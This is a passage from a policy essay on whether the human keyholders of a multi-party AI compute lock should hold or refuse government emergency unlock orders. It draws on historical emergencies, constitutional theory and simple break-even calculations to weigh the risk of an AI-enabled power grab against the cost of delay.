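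Peltz found less abuse where a country had an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency provisions. This finding warrants some caution, because a country with strong courts and a strong opposition is less likely to lose its democracy with or without an emergency. He has since completed a doctoral dissertation at Hamburg on the role of such provisions, *Emergency Powers and Democratic Erosion* (2025).

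A check on legality would catch only a minority of declarations. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies 115 of 853 declarations, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Requiring a second chamber's approval was associated with more unlawful declarations, possibly because governments that expected to lose the vote ignored the requirement.

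*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) closely examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which had all been democracies for at least fifteen years before they declined. The study links emergencies to faster erosion through formal powers, through other powers that work in the same way, and through rhetoric that presents a measure as urgent. Because it covers only countries that declined, it can show how emergencies contribute to erosion but not how often they do. The Israel Democracy Institute, which published the study, acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

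South Korea is the outlier among the five. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law, and the military was instructed to seize the parliament and election commission buildings. Public protest, parliamentary staff and hesitation among the security forces stopped him that night, and he later lost office. A dataset would record the emergency but not these reasons for its failure.

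### The pandemic as a test

In spring 2020, Covid-19 reached nearly every country within months, but only about half of all governments declared an emergency, so researchers could see which kinds of government declare one. By 19 April, 54 per cent of democracies had declared an emergency, compared with 33 per cent of autocracies, according to Verfassungsblog (2020), a website on constitutional law. Autocrats had less to gain from a declaration because they already had sweeping powers.

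International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, found that countries in the middle of the democratic range relied most on states of emergency. Strong democracies could often manage through cooperation between parties and capable administration, and some weak ones could restrict rights without declaring an emergency. This makes it harder to read a declaration as a warning, because the countries that declare emergencies may have been more fragile to begin with, and the most repressive governments may not bother to declare them.

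V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic and 34 at medium risk. The ratings were forecasts that depended on both what governments did with their powers and whether they had declared an emergency. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, held that whether a government declared an emergency or relied on ordinary law did not indicate whether it was likely to abuse its powers. It worried more about governments that acted with little or no parliamentary oversight.

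### From country-years to single orders

All these figures describe countries, mostly in a given year. No dataset covers individual government orders to companies, so nobody can calculate how much more often orders serve a power grab when governments issue them under emergency powers.

Even the national data are patchy. The Recursive, a news site, reports that no single global dataset of states of exception exists. The closest to more detailed data is an event dataset described in the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook v7* (2025), which sorts events into categories such as weakening the judiciary, weakening the legislature and manipulating the civil service. But a keyholder cannot use a list of harmful events to compare abusive orders with ordinary ones. Researchers would have to collect both kinds of order, record the legal basis of each, and judge years later what it had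 been for.

The factor for single orders could be smaller than the one for countries, because a government that is eroding democracy still issues plenty of routine emergency orders, as Hungary's did on fuel prices and farm loans, which would weaken the signal. It could also be larger, because commandeering a compute cluster is far rarer than capping the price of petrol and more useful for a power grab. The country figures don't show which effect is stronger, so a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is at best a starting point for judging an unlock order.

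## Arguments for and against treating emergency orders as suspect

A state of emergency makes the erosion of democracy only modestly more likely, so frequency alone can't justify a stricter test for emergency orders. Anyone who wants keyholders to treat these orders as suspect must also show how emergency powers weaken the evidence keyholders rely on, and what a mistake would cost. The argument has four premises:

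1. Emergency powers remove the checks that make an order's lawfulness evidence of its legitimacy.
2. People who seize power often use emergency powers to do it.
3. Keyholders can't judge a government's intentions directly, so they have to go by outward signs.
4. A wrongful unlock is harder to undo than a delay.

If all four claims are true, an order's emergency basis is a warning sign that keyholders can see, and heeding it does less harm than ignoring it. The conclusion is fairly modest, because a suspect order faces a stricter test than other lawful orders but may still pass it.

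AI governance researchers don't appear to have published a position on emergency unlock orders, though some have addressed related questions. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for rules that would make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition, and lists multi-party authorisation as one option. Only a Defense Department directive now governs those weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, discusses the downsides of AI systems that are loyal to the law. A system that obeyed every lawful command would presumably also obey a lawful emergency decree.

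Constitutional lawyers have long argued about emergency powers, and with new urgency after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their arguments were about courts and legislatures, so they need some adjustment to apply to a keyholder.

### What lawfulness proves without the usual checks

Before an ordinary statute becomes law, its sponsors have to publish a bill and defend it. Other legislators can amend the bill, and people harmed by the law can later sue. A keyholder who receives an order under such a statute can infer that opponents had several chances to stop or expose the power it relies on.

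An emergency power lets one official skip most of those steps. The resulting order may be just as lawful, but keyholders can infer much less from its lawfulness because it has had less scrutiny. Orbán's government, for example, had a legal basis for taking over Kartonpack, and its decree took effect twelve minutes after it was signed.

Posner and Vermeule, two law professors at the University of Chicago, gave the best reason to think that this loss matters little. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they criticised the "strict" view, on which courts should enforce constitutional rules in an emergency exactly as they would at any other time. They preferred the "accommodation" view, which lets the rules relax. They went further in a later book, *Terror in the Balance*. According to *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, they argued there that presidents are on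 average more competent in national security than judges or legislators, and can act faster. Even when a president gets something wrong, they saw little reason to expect the other branches to improve matters.

Defenders of the strict view argue that frightened officials make bad decisions and that the powers they take outlast the crisis, so the state grows stronger with each emergency. Bradley (2013) describes a version of this argument in which courts that defer to the government set precedents that distort the law in normal times.

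Posner and Vermeule doubt both claims. They argue that the same events frighten judges and legislators, so giving them the decision doesn't remove the fear. In a reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule (2004) added that a simple reassessment of the tradeoff could explain why mainstream opinion accepts less liberty for more security. On ratchets, they ask what mechanism would make government power grow in every crisis and never shrink afterwards. They also point out that an emergency can free a country from a stagnant status quo and make good reforms possible.

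The national cases partly support the view that emergency powers shrink again. India's constitution had stronger safeguards in 1979 than before Indira Gandhi's Emergency, and the US Congress ended four outdated emergencies in 1976. But both corrections came after the leaders most responsible had lost power. Hungary's emergency powers also ended only after an election removed the people who used them. Such powers shrink again if voters can still dismiss the government, but a power grab is meant to prevent voters from doing that.

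Posner and Vermeule's case for deference applies to keyholders only to a limited extent, because it is a claim about averages. Most governments that declare emergencies are dealing with a real problem. But even if 99 emergency orders in 100 are issued in good faith, and deference is the best policy in all 99, it could still be a bad policy overall if the remaining order helps a government make itself impossible to remove. We can learn little about that case from an average taken over ordinary policy mistakes.

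Their point about competence still holds, though. A university that holds a key knows less about a cyberattack than the security services do, so it shouldn't decide whether the government's response is sensible. If keyholders apply a stricter test, it should concern who approved the order and who can stop it.

### Rulers who avoid the label

Papen, Gandhi and Orbán all used emergency powers to get around opponents or courts, but none of them faced keyholders who were checking whether orders relied on emergency powers. Once keyholders announce that emergency orders will get extra scrutiny, a ruler who can get the same compute under an ordinary statute has a reason to use the statute instead.

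A leader can do a lot under ordinary law. Hungary's "health crisis" regime of 2020 rested on health legislation and still let the government rule by decree. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the US law of that name as a general-purpose tool for presidential intervention in the economy, which administrations of both parties have used under an ever wider definition of national defence.

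Some pressure doesn't involve an order. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, anonymous sources say Pentagon leaders discussed the Act as leverage over Nvidia's board, but they could not establish what, if anything, reached the company. The Pentagon denies that its leaders discussed this.

A ruler who avoids the emergency label loses time, however. Suppose he needs e days to get a binding order to the keyholders under an emergency power and s days under ordinary law, and the keyholders impose an h-day hold on emergency orders only. He will choose the faster route, which takes either e + h or s days. The hold therefore delays him by h days or s − e days, whichever is less.

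If an emergency order binds in one day and an American rated order gives the company fifteen working days (about 21 calendar days) to answer, a ten-day hold on emergency orders delays the ruler by ten days. A sixty-day hold delays him by only twenty, because he switches to the rated order. Honest governments can switch too, so the same limit applies to the harm that suspicion does to them.

The gap between the two routes varies widely between countries. It almost disappears in the United States if an agency places a rated order for emergency preparedness, since the company may have only six hours to answer. In Hungary, Orbán's two-thirds majority could have passed a statute in days. Extra scrutiny of his decrees would have given keyholders those days and the warning that comes with a published bill.

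Papen had neither a majority in the Reichstag nor another legal ground for taking over Prussia, so he could not have used ordinary powers instead. Keyholders who put emergency orders on hold would have delayed him for the full length of the hold. Treating emergency orders as suspect is therefore much more useful against a ruler who does not control the legislature than against one who does.

### Unelected keyholders and retaliation

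No keyholder in July 1932 could have known that Hindenburg had signed the Prussian decree without a date. Governments classify their reasons and choose their own words, so keyholders have to judge an order by what they can observe. Its legal basis is one of the few things a government usually has to put in writing.

But keyholders who can't judge a government's intentions seem badly placed to obstruct it. Nobody elected the auditing firm or the university. The cloud company has an interest in keeping its paying customers on the chips, among other things, and an international agency answers to many governments besides the one that sent the order. If the government is acting honestly, keyholders who refuse the order delay the elected officials responsible for dealing with the danger.

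Judges are often unelected too, and the lawyers who want them to be less deferential have had to answer the same complaint. *Manufactured Emergencies* recommends a middle course, in which officials lose the benefit of the doubt when there is reason to believe they are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it. Judges would also check the facts behind the claimed emergency. The Dispatch argues that if presidents can invoke an "invasion", a "rebellion" or an "emergency" in normal times, those words have no effect in the statute and the power has no limit.

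Keyholders can't scrutinize an order the way a judge can, because a judge can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. They also lack the public appointment and the duty to give reasons that make an unelected judge tolerable in a democracy. They can, however, wait for a court or legislature to review the order, under a rule published in advance. If the legislature enacted that rule, keyholders who apply it are carrying out the voters' instructions, and much of the objection no longer applies. A rule that keyholders wrote for themselves would be harder to defend.

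A fixed trigger also helps keyholders coordinate, even if it predicts nothing. Stopping a job under a 3-of-5 rule takes three keyholders. If each has to judge the president's honesty privately, they will probably disagree, and the first to refuse will in effect be accusing the government of a plot. With a published rule that emergency orders get extra scrutiny, all five can see that it applies without conferring, and none of them has to accuse anyone.

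The government may still punish keyholders who refuse. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, traces what happened after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's blacklisting and won only in part. One court permanently struck down a supply-chain designation on constitutional and procedural grounds. An appeals court let a second designation stand, so the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its own systems. In June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them eighteen days later. Contractors grew cautious about the company, but more of the public began using its models.

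Anthropic survived, but it's a large company with customers outside the government. A university that depends on public grants might not hold out as long. A government could also refuse to tolerate a lock it doesn't control, and seize the cluster or ban k-of-n authorisation. Keyholders who resist an honest government over a minor order could provoke that reaction and lose the protection before they need it.

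This is a good reason for keyholders to resist rarely and briefly, but not for them to sign every order, since keyholders who always approve protect nobody. A seizure would also be a public act carried out by soldiers or marshals, so a government that wanted compute for a power grab would much prefer to get three approvals quietly.

### When there is no time

The main argument for a hold is that a keyholder who waits can still sign tomorrow, while one who signs may be unable to undo the results. They can refuse the next job, but they can't recall a finished model or reverse a search of a country's telephone records. In some emergencies, though, waiting also does permanent harm, as when people die because a hospital's systems stayed down for another day.

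Holding an emergency order is better than signing it at once when the hold is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. Let p be the chance that the order serves a power grab, W the harm if such an order goes through, and q the average share of that harm that a hold would prevent. Let D be the harm that a hold does if the order is honest. This is true when pqW > (1 − p)D, or equivalently when p > D / (D + qW).

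In this table W is 100, a hold prevents half the harm, and the values of D are invented.

| Honest purpose that the hold delays | Harm from delay (D) | Break-even chance of a power grab |
|---|---|---|
| A search for tax fraud | 0.1 | 0.2 per cent |
| Better flood forecasts | 1 | 2 per cent |
| Repair of hospital networks | 10 | 17 per cent |
| Defence of the power grid during an attack | 50 | 50 per cent |

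The break-even chance rises 250-fold from top to bottom. An emergency basis changes the estimated chance that an order serves a power grab much less, even if it multiplies the odds by 1.5. With the flood forecasts, an order that keyholders would otherwise give a 1.5 per cent chance of serving a power grab rises to about 2.2 per cent, just above the break-even chance. An order that starts at 1 per cent rises only to 1.5 per cent, which is below it, so they should sign. Holding up the hospital repairs would be justified only if the order already looked about 12 per cent likely to be a power grab before anyone read its legal basis.

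An order's legal basis therefore settles the question only in close cases. The harm a delay would cause usually matters more, and keyholders can sometimes check it, because a power failure or a flood is visible from outside.

People who fear AI-enabled coups will object that W is far too small, because a government that no longer needed human cooperation might stay in power for generations. If W is 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even chance for the power grid falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and keyholders should hold nearly every order that raises any real doubt. How much suspicion is justified depends heavily on whether AI could make a power grab permanent, which nobody has been able to test.

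Some emergency orders that affect data centres don't raise the problem. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports an order of October 2026 that authorised a power distributor to direct customers with very large loads to use back-up power if necessary. A rule that held up every emergency order would delay this one, and could help cause the blackout that the order was meant to prevent. But the order didn't require anyone to run a job, so keyholders who were suspicious only of orders to use the compute, or to change the limits on its use, would have let it through.

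Preparation can also shorten the list of jobs that can't wait. The flexHEG designers suggested that authorities could sign some workloads as permanently safe. Keyholders could do this for defensive tools, such as a model that finds and repairs faults in the grid's software. Responding to a familiar kind of attack would then need no unlock order. A new kind of attack might require a job that nobody had approved, in which case both unlocking and refusing would carry risk.

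### Does suspicion make keyholders sovereign?

Carl Schmitt would probably have seen a keyholder's hold as a claim to rule. *Political Theology* (1922) opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, which for Schmitt means deciding both whether there is an extreme emergency and what to do about it. He thought that no rule could settle either matter beforehand, because nobody can foresee the details of a real emergency, and that a constitution can at most name the person who may act.

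Schmitt found the same idea in the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin. Bodin argued that if a prince had to consult a senate or the people before suspending a law in an emergency, he would have to accept that they could do without him. Rule would then alternate between the prince and the people, which Bodin thought contrary to all reason and law.

A 3-of-5 rule does force a government to consult in this way. If keyholders may refuse permanently, they share in deciding how to respond to the emergency whenever the response needs compute. That would transfer power to them, and the transfer would grow as governments hand more work to AI. Supporters of k-of-n authorisation should admit this, because it's a strong reason against giving unelected keyholders a permanent veto.

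A hold transfers much less power to the keyholders. While they wait, the declaration stands, the government's other decrees bind everyone, and the police and the army still take its orders. The keyholders have asked a second institution to confirm one use of one resource, and they sign if it does. They haven't ruled on whether there is an emergency. They also can't suspend a law or start a job that no one requested, so they have none of the positive powers of Schmitt's sovereign.

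Schmitt anticipated arrangements like this and conceded that mutual control, time limits or a list of permitted measures would make the question of sovereignty less significant without eliminating it. That is enough for keyholders, who only need to make it harder for one person to have the last word alone and immediately. The people who stopped Yoon's martial law in South Korea, for example, did not have to be sovereign to do it.

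Keyholders who follow a fixed rule take less power than those who judge each case, which weakens the charge that they have become sovereign. But Schmitt was right that fixed rules fit unforeseen emergencies badly, so a rule that leaves keyholders no discretion will sometimes delay an order that any sensible person would have signed.

Schmitt's definition also helps show who currently decides. An American president can declare an emergency without anyone's agreement and keep it going with the support of 34 senators. Strong's foreword to the English edition repeats a warning that American statutes already contain enough open-ended emergency powers to give the executive a free hand over every part of the country. That is close to the truth about the first of Schmitt's two decisions, but it goes too far overall, since the Supreme Court has struck down both Truman's steel seizure and Trump's emergency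 tariffs.

### Ackerman, Gross and Dyzenhaus

Three legal scholars who wanted to answer Schmitt, or at least avoid his conclusion, disagreed about who should hold a government to account in an emergency. Each position implies a different policy for keyholders.

Ackerman (2004) would rely on legislatures to check emergency powers. Writing in The American Prospect, he proposed that a president should be able to act alone for only a week or two while Congress considers whether to continue the emergency. A majority of both houses could then extend it for two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. He called this a "supermajoritarian escalator", and said he was not committed to the particular numbers.

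Under Ackerman's rules, 21 of 100 senators could eventually end an emergency by refusing to renew it. The rising threshold would also have constrained Orbán's bloc in Hungary, which had slightly more than two thirds of the seats and so could meet the country's fixed two-thirds threshold alone. Under Ackerman's rules, the bloc would have passed the 60 per cent vote but failed the 70 per cent vote, about four and a half months after the declaration, unless some of the opposition voted to extend the emergency.

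A keyholder who followed Ackerman would be fairly lenient toward an order in the first two weeks, and stricter with each renewal that lacked votes from outside the governing party. This approach suits orders for continuing access to a cluster, but not an order for a single irreversible job, because a government could finish the job in those two weeks, before it needs any vote.

Ackerman's critics attacked a different weakness. His scheme allowed the government to detain people for a limited period after an attack. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected that this overlooked the wrong of locking people up without grounds to suspect them individually. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted all talk of setting the normal constitution aside in emergencies. In a later essay in the exchange, *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) restated his fear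 that fundamental rights would be broadly and permanently destroyed, which a bounded emergency regime was supposed to prevent. The dispute matters for keyholders because a procedure can limit how long a power lasts and still permit acts that are wrong even for a day. For example, an order to identify every protester in the country would still be unacceptable if 80 per cent of a legislature had voted for it.

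In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) argued that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to act outside the law, provided they admit it openly and accept the consequences. He preferred this to an emergency regime. Afterwards, the public can approve what the officials did through an election or an act of indemnity, or punish them through the courts. Officials can't know beforehand which it will be, and Gross wanted this uncertainty to make them think hard before breaking the law.

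The proposal is based on the belief that emergency laws don't stay confined to emergencies. Gross describes people growing used to exceptional powers, governments asking for greater powers in the next crisis, and court precedents persisting after the danger has gone. On this view, if officials act illegally and say so, the exceptional powers don't become part of the law.

Under this approach, keyholders would treat a decree that claims full legality under emergency powers as suspect. They would have more reason to trust a minister who wrote "no law permits this, I am ordering it anyway, and I will answer for it," because a named person would then have a great deal to lose. Keyholders who defied a lawful order would likewise have to do so openly, explain themselves and accept a trial.

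Gross's deterrent gives officials good reason to be careful if they expect to face voters and judges afterwards. It fails against the ruler keyholders fear most, one who is planning a power grab and expects to control both. Gandhi faced the voters 21 months after the arrests because she chose to call an election, while Hitler never faced a free election again.

In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus draws on cases from Britain, Australia and Canada to argue that legality can hold throughout an emergency if judges, the legislature and the executive all help maintain it, which may require new institutions. He rejects both the idea of a lawless space for emergencies and the idea that officials should step outside the law to deal with them. In his introduction, he discusses the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a British tribunal with expertise in national security, where people the government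 detained as security risks could contest that finding.

Dyzenhaus distinguished legal black holes, where the government acts without any legal constraint, from grey holes, where a person has some procedural rights but too few to contest the government's case effectively. He thought grey holes were worse, because they make arbitrary power look lawful. India's Supreme Court created a black hole in 1976 when it held that no detainee could bring a habeas corpus petition. An appeal against a rated order would be a grey hole if it went only to another official in the Commerce Department, but American companies can also go to court.

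A keyholder could apply this distinction before signing by asking whether an independent body can review the order, whether that body will see the evidence, and whether it can reject the order in time to make a difference. A hearing that lacks these features should reassure keyholders less than an honest admission that there was no hearing, because its main effect is to make signing feel safe.

| Scholar | Who holds the government to account | What would reassure a keyholder | Where it fails |
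|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | Legislators, by growing majorities | Recent votes from outside the governing party | A harmful job in the first two weeks |
| Gross | Voters and courts, afterwards | A named official who admits breaking the law | A ruler who will control the later judgement |
| Dyzenhaus | Judges, legislators and officials, throughout | Independent review with the power to refuse | Courts that are slow or under pressure |

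Of the three, Dyzenhaus's test comes closest to what keyholders need, because it gives them something to check when they have to decide, before the harm happens. It needs a court or tribunal that can answer within days, and neither the State Court at Leipzig nor India's Supreme Court was nearly that fast. Where judges are too slow, a vote that includes the opposition is probably the better sign, and Ackerman's rising majorities are a sensible way to judge whether access should continue.

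Gross and Dyzenhaus disagree most about how keyholders should respond when a minister admits that no law covers the order and pleads necessity. Dyzenhaus would have them refuse. On Gross's view, they might sign, publish the minister's admission and face judgement alongside him. If the job is short and defensive and the disaster is obvious, Gross's position is stronger, since few juries would convict people for saving a city's water supply. If the job would give the government lasting power over its opponents, keyholders should follow Dyzenhaus and refuse, because there may be no independent court left to judge them later.

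## What a rule of suspicion would say, tested on past orders

A keyholder that doesn't think about emergency powers until an order arrives will probably do whatever its lawyers consider least risky. Keyholders can avoid this by agreeing on a rule beforehand and publishing it. They have to decide what makes an order suspect and how they will respond to one.

### Four possible rules

Keyholders could respond to emergency orders in four ways:

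1. Treat them like any other order. The keyholders check that the order is genuine and lawful, and sign if it is.
2. Require more justification. The keyholders sign only after the government has answered a fixed list of questions in writing, such as what danger the job addresses and who can review the order.
3. Impose a hold. The keyholders wait for a fixed period, perhaps three days or ten, so that a court or legislature can step in.
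4. Refuse outright. The keyholders never sign an order that rests on emergency powers.

Equal treatment would stop a forged order or one from a mutinous colonel, but it would have required keyholders to sign for Hitler's government on 28 February 1933. Outright refusal of emergency orders would have stopped that one, but it would also stop every order made in good faith. If three keyholders in a 3-of-5 scheme adopted that policy, no government could unlock the cluster under emergency powers, and any government that expected a real emergency would have good reason to abolish the scheme first.

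Asking for more justification is easy, but any competent ministry can write plausible answers. Papen, for example, could have pointed to real street violence. The answers are still useful because a named official has to take responsibility for them and a judge can test them later. Keyholders can also ask their questions during a hold, so these two rules work well together.

A hold is useful only if somebody else uses the time. It also needs enough participants, which in a 3-of-5 scheme means three.

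### Labels and features

Under a label rule, keyholders hold any order based on an emergency power. Under a feature rule, they hold an order because of what it would do or how the government issued it, whatever law it cites. A label is usually easy to check, but a ruler can avoid the label by using an everyday statute. Features take more work to check, and some reveal much more than others.

The first candidate for a suspicious feature is that whoever issued the order also declared the emergency. This was true of Hindenburg, of the Hungarian government in 2020, and of every American president who has declared an emergency and then issued orders under it. Most honest emergency orders share this feature, so suspecting every order that has it would be little different from suspecting every order labeled an emergency. Keyholders can still use it to decide whose assurances to discount when they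 look for someone to confirm the order.

Legitimate orders are often secret too. A government under cyberattack has good reason to hide which of its systems are failing. It has much less reason to hide from a judge that it has used the keys, so keyholders should worry more if they are forbidden to show an order to a court than if they are only forbidden to show it to a newspaper.

A missing end date is quick to spot, but a ruler can easily add one and then keep renewing the powers, as Orbán did. An end date also does little to limit an order for a single job if the results last.

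An order that replaces keyholders is a better warning sign than one that demands compute. A government fighting a flood needs compute, but it rarely needs to replace an auditor who holds a key. A government may have innocent reasons to replace a keyholder, such as bankruptcy or fraud, but these seldom arise in the same week as an emergency.

The most serious feature is use against domestic opponents, and it is also the hardest to recognise, since governments tend to call their opponents terrorists. The data a job uses may reveal it. For example, repairing network faults doesn't require a list of party members or the location of legislators' phones. If keyholders aren't allowed to see what data a job uses, they could treat this feature as present until someone independent has checked the data.

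A ruler planning a power grab wants control of the keyholders and the use of compute against his opponents, so he can't give those up as easily as he can drop the emergency label or write in an end date. A workable feature rule would therefore hold any order that replaces a keyholder or allows compute to be used against domestic opponents, and any order that is both secret and without an end date.

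### What Article 4 and the Siracusa Principles add

Keyholders can take some of their questions from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that lets a state suspend, or derogate from, some of its human rights obligations in an emergency. Article 4 sets the conditions, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) interprets them. The emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the state must have officially proclaimed it. The state may then take only the measures that the situation strictly requires. It may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and it can never suspend certain rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture.

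The Committee also insists that a state justify each measure separately from the emergency itself. A keyholder can accept that an emergency is real and still ask why it requires this particular job. A valid declaration doesn't establish that everything done under it is necessary, which is a reason to examine an order's features.

The *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (UN Economic and Social Council, 1985), which are not a treaty, set out more detailed tests. Economic difficulties alone can't justify derogation, and neither can internal unrest that falls short of a grave and imminent threat. Hindenburg's decree of July 1930 would have been hard to justify under the first test, and Gandhi's reliance on "internal disturbance" under the second, though the Covenant did not yet apply to either. The state bears the burden of justifying derogation, and its own authorities'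 judgement is not conclusive.

Under another of the Siracusa Principles, a measure isn't strictly required if ordinary measures would be adequate. The Committee thinks ordinary limits on movement and assembly are generally sufficient even in a natural catastrophe, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident. Keyholders could routinely ask which ordinary power the government considered and why it was not enough. Gandhi's ministers would have struggled to answer, since they already had a detention law.

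A state that derogates must immediately notify the other parties through the UN Secretary-General. The notice should include the proclamation, the laws behind it, the period it covers, the reasons and the expected effect on rights. Keyholders could ask for the same documents, and a government that already owes them to other states could hardly call the request unreasonable. But a missing notice is weak evidence of bad faith, because states have often neglected this duty or sent only a summary, as the UN Human Rights Committee complains.

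These standards protect rights, so they don't help with every unlock order. A job that forecasts floods, for example, suspends nobody's rights. The Covenant doesn't protect property, so it offers little to a company that loses its cluster. A job that identifies protesters clearly affects privacy and freedom of assembly, but no international body could rule on it within hours. The standards are most useful as a list of questions that keyholders can defend as neutral.

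### When a hold is worth its cost

Let C be the cost of delaying a genuine order, L the loss from obeying an abusive one, and p the probability that the order is abusive. By the earlier break-even formula, in simpler notation, a hold is worth its cost when:

p > C/(C + L)

This assumes that the hold prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, L should be halved.

Suppose that L is 50 times C, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Suppose also that 1 order in 100 is abusive, that an emergency label multiplies the odds of abuse by 1.5, and that one further feature multiplies them by 5. The odds start at 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. The label alone raises them to 0.0152, a probability of 1.5 per cent, so keyholders should sign. If the order also has the further feature, the odds rise to 0.0758, a probability of 7 per cent, and keyholders should hold.

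All these numbers are illustrative. The 1.5 loosely follows the data on countries, and nobody has measured the others. A multiplier of 5 would be right if, for example, half of abusive orders had the feature and only a tenth of honest ones did. Other values give other answers:

| Share of orders that are abusive | L as a multiple of C | Threshold | No label | Label only | Label and one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
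| 1% | 50 | 2.0% | 1.0%, sign | 1.5%, sign | 7.0%, hold |
| 1% | 10 | 9.1% | 1.0%, sign | 1.5%, sign | 7.0%, sign |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99% | 1.0%, hold | 1.5%, hold | 7.0%, hold |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.0% | 0.1%, sign | 0.15%, sign | 0.7%, sign |
| 1.5% | 50 | 2.0% | 1.5%, sign | 2.2%, hold | 10.3%, hold |
| 5% | 50 | 2.0% | 5.0%, hold | 7.3%, hold | 28.3%, hold |

The label alone changes the decision in only one row. With L at 50C, it does so only if the starting probability is between 1.3 and 2 per cent. Below that range, the label is too weak to justify a hold, and above it keyholders should hold orders even without the label.

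The starting probability and the ratio of L to C matter much more than the guess of 5 for the feature. In the first row, an emergency order would reach the threshold even if the feature multiplied the odds by only 1.32. If only 1 order in 1,000 is abusive, one feature isn't enough to reach the threshold. Two features that each multiply the odds by 5 would raise the probability to 3.6 per cent, but only if they were independent. Secrecy and a missing end date probably tend to occur together, so multiplying 5 by 5 would count some of the same evidence twice.

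Refusal needs stronger evidence than a hold does. If refusing a genuine order does 20C of harm and L is still 50C, refusing is better than signing only when the probability of abuse exceeds 20/70, or about 29 per cent. No single row of the table quite reaches that threshold. Keyholders could reasonably start with a hold and refuse only if they learn something worse during it.

### Martial law in South Korea

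South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of "anti-state" activities. His decree banned the work of the Assembly and of political parties. Soldiers broke windows to enter the Assembly building. Police blocked the gates, so some legislators climbed over the walls. At 01:02 the next morning, 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to lift martial law. The cabinet lifted it at 04:30, about six hours after it began.

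The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an unofficial translation of the ruling, sets out why the declaration was unlawful. The court found that there was no war or comparable crisis, and that the president's quarrel with the Assembly over impeachments and the budget belonged in ordinary politics. The justices accepted that he may have felt governance was paralysed, and they also criticised the Assembly for failing to compromise. But as the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* explains, a president's subjective sense of crisis is not enough to justify such a declaration.

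Yoon also broke procedure. He briefly told the prime minister and nine other ministers his plan, without giving them a chance to respond. The prime minister and the responsible ministers did not countersign the proclamation, and Yoon did not meet the constitution's requirement to notify the Assembly without delay. A keyholder who asked for the countersigned text that night could have discovered that the signatures were missing without knowing Yoon's motives.

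The same request might have failed a week later. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that the court made a seven-year sentence final in July 2026, partly because Yoon had falsified the official proclamation to hide the missing deliberation and then destroyed it. Keyholders should demand the full document when the order arrives and keep a dated copy, because a complete-looking document that appears later proves very little.

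Yoon's government also tried to track people down, a task for which AI would be well suited. The defence minister told a military intelligence commander to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and the leaders of several parties, in case the government wanted to arrest them. The commander asked the national intelligence service for help. With access to phone records and a large cluster, officials might have tracked every legislator instead of 14 people. Lifting martial law takes a majority of all members, or 151 votes, so stopping 40 of the 190 members who voted to lift it from reaching the chamber would have defeated the motion.

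### The two rules on past orders

Suppose the government in each case below had sent keyholders an unlock order under the same power and for the same purpose as its real order. The table counts a held order as wrongly held if it did not serve a power grab, and an obeyed order as wrongly obeyed if it did. Under the label rule, keyholders hold every order that depends on a claimed emergency. The feature rule is the one proposed above.

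| Order | Purpose, with hindsight | Label rule | Feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebert's economic decrees, 1923 | Fighting inflation | Wrongly held | Rightly obeyed |
| Ebert's troops in Saxony, 1923 | Defending the republic | Wrongly held | Wrongly held |
| Reichstag Fire Decree, 1933 | Power grab | Rightly held | Rightly held |
| Truman's steel seizure, 1952 | Keeping weapons production going | Wrongly held, though the order was unlawful | Obeyed, though the order was unlawful |
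| India's Emergency, 1975 | Power grab | Rightly held | Rightly held |
| Hungary's takeover of Kartonpack, 2020 | Uncertain, but hard to explain by the epidemic | Probably rightly held | Probably rightly held |
| Ventilator orders, 2020 | Treating Covid patients | Rightly obeyed | Rightly obeyed |
| Threat against Anthropic, 2026 | Disputed | Obeyed, perhaps wrongly | Held, perhaps wrongly |
| South Korea's martial law, 2024 | Power grab | Rightly held | Rightly held |

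Both rules catch the three clear power grabs, and both wrongly hold Ebert's order on Saxony. He was using force against political opponents, and a keyholder could not easily have told that apart from persecution from the order alone. But the Reichstag could have confirmed the order, so the hold could have been short. Under either rule, keyholders should release an order early once a body that the issuer doesn't control has approved it.

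The steel seizure shows why keyholders need an ordinary legal check as well as a test for power grabs. Truman wasn't trying to escape elections, and he returned the mills when he lost in court, so a good test should not flag his order. But no statute authorised the order, and a lawyer checking for one would have discovered that.

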